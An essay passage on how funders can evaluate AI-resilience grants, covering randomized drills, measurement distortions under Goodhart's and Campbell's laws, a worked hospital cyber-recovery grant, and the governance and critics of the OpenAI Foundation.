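Forecasts about common harms are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026. The median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. The FBI's figure for 2031 will show which experts were close, given the pace of progress that occurred. But the $24 billion gap is not an estimate of what resilience spending could save, because the experts were asked to consider different speeds of AI progress rather than different safeguards.

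A funder could ask forecasters to predict results that will be known soon, such as how many hours hospitals will take on average to restore their records in next year's drill, with and without a grant. If the funder chose at random which hospitals received grants first, it could score each forecast against the average result for the matching group. Forecasters who did well would deserve more weight on questions whose answers nobody can check, though skill at predicting drills may not carry over to predicting pandemics.

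### Scenarios nobody tests

All four methods depend on someone's choice of what to test. Banks need a plausible attack, exercise organizers need a virus, engineers need a germ to spray, and forecasters need a question. A program's overall effect is:

overall effect = w × e₁ + (1 − w) × e₂

Here w is the share of expected harm that comes from threats like the ones tested, e₁ is the fraction of that harm the program removes, and e₂ is the fraction of all other expected harm it removes. Suppose drills show that the hospital network's investment removes 80 percent of the loss, and half of the expected harm comes from failures like those in the drills. The investment then removes 80 percent of all expected harm if it works equally well against other failures, but only 40 percent if it does nothing against them. More drills of the same kind would improve the estimate of e₁, but an evaluator would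 still have to assume w and e₂.

The British government has already made one damaging assumption of this sort. When COVID-19 arrived, its only pandemic strategy was a 2011 influenza plan that was meant to be flexible enough for other diseases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) concluded that the plan's flaws had affected the whole system of preparedness. The inquiry recommended that planners stop relying on a single worst case for each risk and assess a wider range of scenarios. Ministers say that the lessons of Pegasus will also apply to a range of diseases, which may be true, but an exercise with one virus can't show that.

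Organizers can partly solve this by varying the scenario. Mackinnon and Benjamin suggest changing how long a disruption lasts, what time of day it starts, how many firms it hits and whether the first backup also fails. With four services, three durations, three starting times and a backup that either works or doesn't, a hospital would have 72 possible drills. An evaluator could pick six at random each year. Staff couldn't rehearse for a particular one, and the average result would be an unbiased estimate of the average across all 72.

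A surprise drill can also roughly test whether a program is general. Outsiders who haven't seen the hospital's plans could design one about as severe as a drill that staff have practiced. Suppose the hospital loses 60 percent-days in the practiced drill. Losing 70 in the surprise drill would suggest that its preparations work against more than the practiced scenario, while losing 250 would suggest that staff had mainly learned to handle that scenario.

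Some companies go further and cause real failures. Engineers at Netflix wrote a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, so their colleagues have to build services that keep running when servers fail. A hospital couldn't do this with life-support equipment, but it could do it with a copy of its booking system.

Even random drills come from a list that someone wrote. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that in complex systems it can be impossible to foresee how failures will interact. Organizers can combine failures that seem unrelated, such as a power cut and a corrupted staff directory. This makes the tests less predictable, but it doesn't measure how much of the risk remains untested.

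### Harms without an agreed function

Many of the disasters that experts expect from AI would interrupt a service. In a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey, forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the likely causes of a major disaster. For such interruptions, evaluators can usually agree on what to measure, such as the share of homes with power.

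Gradual harms are much harder to measure. If people slowly lose skills because they rely on AI, there is no moment when the disruption starts and no obvious level of skill that counts as 100 percent. People may also get used to the decline. If a skill falls by 2 percent a year and evaluators compare it only with the year before, they will report a 2 percent loss each year, even though 18 percent of the skill is gone after ten years.

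Evaluators can track particular skills by having people work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using AI for other patients. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop, but a regular test of this kind would still reveal a decline. It wouldn't show which skills society needs to keep. Doctors losing the ability to recognize cancer would worry many more people than accountants losing speed at long division.

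Erosion of trust is even harder to measure, because more trust isn't always better. If AI-generated videos become common, people should become more suspicious of videos. A 10-point drop in a survey of trust in the media could mean that people were confused or that they had learned to be careful. A funder could measure something narrower, such as how often people in an experiment can tell a real emergency warning from a fake one. That experiment would have a clear baseline and result, but it would cover only a small part of what people mean by erosion of trust.

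## What happens when funders demand numbers, and how to design around it

A drill can show how fast a hospital restores its records, but not everything else a resilience program is supposed to achieve. If a funder pays for good drill results, hospital staff have a reason to neglect work that no drill covers. Supporters of general resilience spending can therefore reply to critics that demanding measurable results moves money toward whatever is easy to count, whether or not it matters more.

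### How rewards displace uncounted work

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) model an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them accurately. If time spent on one task leaves less for the others, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed salary with no bonus.

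Suppose a hospital's security team has 100 units of effort to spend. Some goes to work the funder counts, such as training staff and installing software. The rest goes to work nobody counts, such as agreeing with nearby hospitals on who will take emergency patients during an attack. The benefit is:

benefit = √(counted effort × uncounted effort)

An even split gives a benefit of √(50 × 50) = 50. If a reward for counted work shifts the split to 90 counted and 10 uncounted, the benefit falls to √(90 × 10) = 30. The funder sees the 80 percent increase in counted work but not the 40 percent fall in benefit.

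A reward might also make the team work harder, but at the 90–10 split the team would need about 167 units of effort, two-thirds more than before, to get back to a benefit of 50. The formula assumes the hospital needs both kinds of work. If one could fully replace the other, the shift would do no harm.

Two better-known rules describe similar problems. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control behavior. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a number influences decisions, the more people will corrupt it and distort the work it is supposed to track.

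### Which programs suffer most

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether their managers can observe "outputs", which are what staff do from day to day, and "outcomes", which are how the world changes as a result. Managers at a tax office can observe both, since they can count the returns staff process and the money that comes in. Managers of a school can observe neither very well, because a principal can't watch every lesson or easily separate the school's effect on a child from the family's. Wilson thought managers in this position would be tempted to concentrate on whatever they could measure.

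Wilson's description of an army in peacetime fits much resilience work better. Officers can inspect all the training, but they can't find out how well the soldiers would fight until a war. A hospital's cyber response team is in a similar position between attacks, and a realistic drill is a reasonable test of it. A program that teaches the public to use AI sensibly is closer to the school, so demanding numbers would probably damage it more.

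Andrew Natsios, who ran the US foreign aid agency USAID from 2001 to 2006, applied Wilson's ideas to aid. In *The Clash of the Counter-Bureaucracy and Development* (2010), he argued that the aid programs that are easiest to measure are the least transformational. An aid agency can count the medicines it delivers this year, but helping a country build a working health ministry may take a decade and depends on people the agency doesn't control. Natsios blamed auditors and budget officials for pushing USAID toward programs that are easy to measure.

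AI resilience funders could easily make the same choice. Microsoft offers cheap security products to rural US hospitals, and the National Rural Health Association's *700 rural hospitals and counting* (2025) leads with the number of hospitals in its headline. One of them, Dahl Memorial in Montana, reports "immense operational efficiencies". Those are a real benefit, but neither they nor the number of hospitals shows how quickly any of the hospitals could recover from an attack.

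Natsios based his rule mainly on experience, including years of dealing with the auditors he criticized, and it has important exceptions. Health workers eradicated smallpox by tracking cases until there were none left, and few aid programs have changed more lives. Measurable programs can be transformational, but a funder who funds only measurable programs will still miss some transformational ones.

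### What the critics can answer

Critics can answer that a funder without any test can't distinguish neglected value from waste. The manager of a failing program can always say that nobody can measure its benefits.

The square-root example also supports them. Suppose that without a test, the hospital's team does only 40 units of useful work, evenly split. The benefit is then 20, less than the 30 it would produce under a crude reward. The team would have to do 60 units without a test to match the crude reward. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard people work when nobody checks. A dedicated hospital team might barely slow down, while a contractor who expects the funder to renew the contract regardless might do very little.

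Funders can also tie rewards to tests for only part of the work. Holmström and Milgrom suggested giving easily measured tasks to some workers and hard-to-measure tasks to others. A hospital network could pay a contractor for each backup that passes a test and pay someone else a fixed salary to arrange help from nearby hospitals, so that the payment per backup gives no one a reason to neglect those arrangements.

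### Rules that don't require proof of an avoided disaster

A funder can hold a program to account without proving that it prevented anything. Before paying, the funder and the grantee write down each step by which the money should reduce harm, so that a reviewer can later find any step that failed. They measure the starting conditions, and they agree in advance on which results would end the grant, because people who have already spent the money can describe almost any result as progress.

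The funder then pays in stages, so that ending a grant early saves money. It sets aside an evaluation budget and pays the evaluators directly, so the grantee can't cut the evaluation when money runs short. Independent reviewers examine the results, along with important work that the tests don't cover. A public register lists the purpose, promised results, payments and evaluation of every grant, including those that failed. Researchers can use the register to reclassify the spending independently.

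The OpenAI Foundation has taken some steps in this direction. When Zaremba outlined its resilience program in June 2026, he set no baselines or targets but promised to share more about its strategies and first grants. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 nonprofits sharing $50 million through its separate community program. These grants are unrestricted, so recipients decide how to use the money, including whether to use any particular AI product.

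Applying every rule to grants this small would be wasteful. They average about $307,000, and spending 15 percent of each on evaluation would cost $7.5 million in total but buy only a $46,000 study of each grantee. The foundation could instead pick 16 grantees at random after they have spent the money and study each one properly for $100,000, or $1.6 million in total. No grantee would know in advance whether it would be picked. Light rules also have benefits. PICO California, a community organizing network that belongs to a coalition critical of OpenAI, received $450,000 from the program's first round. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), PICO's director said that the application was fairly light and that the grant came with no unusual limits on advocacy.

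### A worked grant for local hospitals

Larger grants can justify the full set of rules. Suppose a foundation offers $4 million over three years to help local hospitals recover from cyberattacks. Forty hospitals apply, and the foundation picks 20 at random. The money pays for offline backups, a shared response team that is always on call, and practice working on paper. The other 20 hospitals take the same tests as the funded ones, in return for first claim on a second grant if this one succeeds.

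| Rule | How it applies to this grant |
|---|---|
| Route to less harm | Backups and the response team speed up the recovery of patient records, so hospitals delay less care and turn away fewer ambulances |
| Baseline | Evaluators wipe a copy of each hospital's records system and time the recovery, which averages 96 hours in both groups |
| Target | An average of 48 hours after 18 months |
| Result that ends the grant | After 18 months, the funded hospitals are less than 24 hours faster than the others |
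| Staged payment | $0.6 million at the start, $1.3 million after the baseline tests and $1.5 million if the hospitals pass at 18 months |
| Evaluation budget | $0.6 million for three rounds of tests at 40 hospitals, at $5,000 per test |
| Independent review | Emergency managers from another region interview staff and check agreements with nearby hospitals |
| Public register | The foundation publishes these terms at the start and the results within three months of each round |

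The foundation relies on tests because real attacks are too rare. US healthcare organizations reported 460 ransomware attacks to the FBI in 2025, according to MedCity News. If all of them had hit hospitals, of which the country has roughly 6,000, a group of 20 hospitals would average about 1.5 attacks a year. The true figure could be lower, since the total includes other healthcare organizations, or higher, since some victims don't report attacks.

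The same figures allow a rough break-even estimate for the grant. Over three years, the 20 hospitals would expect about 4.5 attacks. The National Rural Health Association (2026) lists system downtime (81 percent), delayed or canceled care (42 percent) and ambulance diversion (33 percent) among the disruptions from ransomware. If 81 percent of attacks cause downtime, about 3.6 of the 4.5 would, and recovering 48 hours sooner each time would save about 7.3 hospital-days of downtime. The grant would then break even if a day without records costs a hospital and its patients about $550,000.

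That is a lot for a small hospital. The grant would be easier to justify if the backups keep working well after the three years, or if there is a serious chance of an attack on many hospitals at once. The calculation shows what a supporter has to believe, but it doesn't prove that the grant is worthwhile. There is good reason not to take it further, because the break-even cost doubles to about $1.1 million a day if the hospitals recover only 24 hours sooner.

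Now suppose that after 18 months the funded hospitals need 60 hours on average and the others need 78. The funded hospitals improved by 36 hours, but the others improved by 18 without the grant, so the grant accounts for only about 18 of the 36. The foundation ends the grant and saves the $1.7 million it would have spent on the last payment and the final tests. It should still give the hospitals a few months' notice, because they may have canceled other arrangements.

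The test will sometimes lead to the wrong decision by chance. If recovery times have a standard deviation of 30 hours, the measured gap between the groups has a standard error of 30 × √(2/20), or about 9.5 hours. A program that really saves 40 hours would then have about a 5 percent chance of failing the test, while a useless one would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing. With only five hospitals in each group, the effective program would fail about 20 percent of the time.

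The comparison group also helps with additionality, because many hospitals can already get help elsewhere. According to the National Rural Health Association, Microsoft gives eligible rural hospitals discounts of 60 to 75 percent on many products, and offered all rural hospitals free Windows 10 security updates for up to 250 devices until October 14, 2026. Google has a similar program. Hospitals in both groups can use these offers, so the foundation won't mistake their effects for its own. It should also refuse to pay full price for software a hospital could get at a discount.

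The foundation could ask hospitals to share the cost. In Massachusetts, the Mass Cyber Center's *NOFO No. 2026-Cyber-01* offers local governments, small businesses and nonprofits up to a third of the cost of security monitoring for up to three years. Recipients who pay the rest probably value the service, and they are better prepared for the grant to end. But the poorest hospitals, which may need the most help, may be unable to pay two-thirds of the bill.

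The grant should also protect work that the recovery test doesn't measure. The foundation pays nothing extra for recovery faster than 48 hours, so the team has little reason to keep cutting recovery time instead of talking to nearby hospitals. Evaluators count a system as restored only if a sample of its records is accurate, because a rushed recovery could bring back corrupted data.

The reviewers might find that a grant has failed its test but achieved something valuable that nobody planned to measure. The foundation could let them recommend a single extension, as long as they publish their reasons. If it allowed no exceptions, it would be back to funding only what it can count, but without these limits every failing grantee would ask for one.

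### Who can enforce the rules

A foundation can enforce these rules against a hospital by withholding the next payment. Making the foundation itself follow them is harder, because private funders have no equivalent of the GAO and mostly answer to their own boards.

US charities must file tax forms, but these contain little information about results. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, cites accounting professor Brian Mittendorf's caution that the forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission. State attorneys general have more power, since they supervise charities and can take them to court.

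In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used this power when OpenAI restructured its business. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a formal statement of no objection after a review of more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California signed an agreement with OpenAI, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published. It includes these conditions:

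- The company must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission.
- Members of a foundation board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter.
- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain major changes, such as a change in who controls the company. The attorney general can hire experts to review them at the foundation's expense.
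- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.
- A San Francisco court will settle disputes.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI uses its charitable assets for their intended purpose (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). But the agreement doesn't set a minimum for the foundation's giving or require anyone to evaluate its grants, and the company, not the foundation, must publish an annual report. The conditions are much better suited to preventing a takeover or an unsafe release than to finding out whether a resilience grant worked.

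### What nonprofit critics say

Critics doubt that the foundation is independent enough to supervise anything. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control over the company "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values. Some evidence has since appeared. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to model releases and met no resistance, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, acknowledges. Little is known about what prompted the requests.

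OpenAI met the deadline for a second independent director in September 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* notes that nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards, and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

The overlap matters for resilience grants because the foundation may have to choose between the public's interest and the company's. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the foundation might avoid funding research that exposes risks in OpenAI's models, and might favor job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. Neither bias would show up in a spending total. A register that also listed rejected proposals, with the applicants' permission, would help outsiders look for both.

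The coalition's 2026 update also raises an additionality problem. In June, the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from company funds. If OpenAI would otherwise have contributed from its own funds, the foundation's contribution mainly saved the company money.

Other critics object to how little the foundation gives. The Chronicle of Philanthropy explains that the foundation is legally a public charity, so it doesn't have to follow the rule that private foundations pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. Five percent of its $167 billion holding in OpenAI is about $8.4 billion, more than eight times what it planned to give in the year from March 2026. It would probably have to sell shares to pay that much, since the holding consists of $140.2 billion in equity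 and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The critics have a point about pace, especially if OpenAI's leaders are right that powerful AI is coming soon. But a payout rule measures only how much a foundation spends. A foundation that suddenly had to spend $8.4 billion a year could comply by funding weak projects quickly, and large equipment grants would be the easiest way to spend that much.

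California has dealt with the independence problem differently. In the 1990s, the state let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only after they had permanently set aside their charitable assets. The deals created separately governed institutions such as the California Endowment. OpenAI could give an independent board control of the grants and leave the present board its power over the company, including the power to stop a release. That would address the objection that a fully separate foundation would lose this power.

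The foundation can currently adopt strict grant rules voluntarily, and its board can drop them when a favored program fails. The foundation could make the rules harder to drop by hiring outside evaluators under contracts that guarantee their right to publish. Not For Private Gain also calls for OpenAI's first annual report, which had not appeared by September 2026, to explain why the foundation's spending furthers its mission and whether the money is being spent fast enough. A table of what each grant was meant to achieve and what it did achieve would help answer those questions more than another total would.
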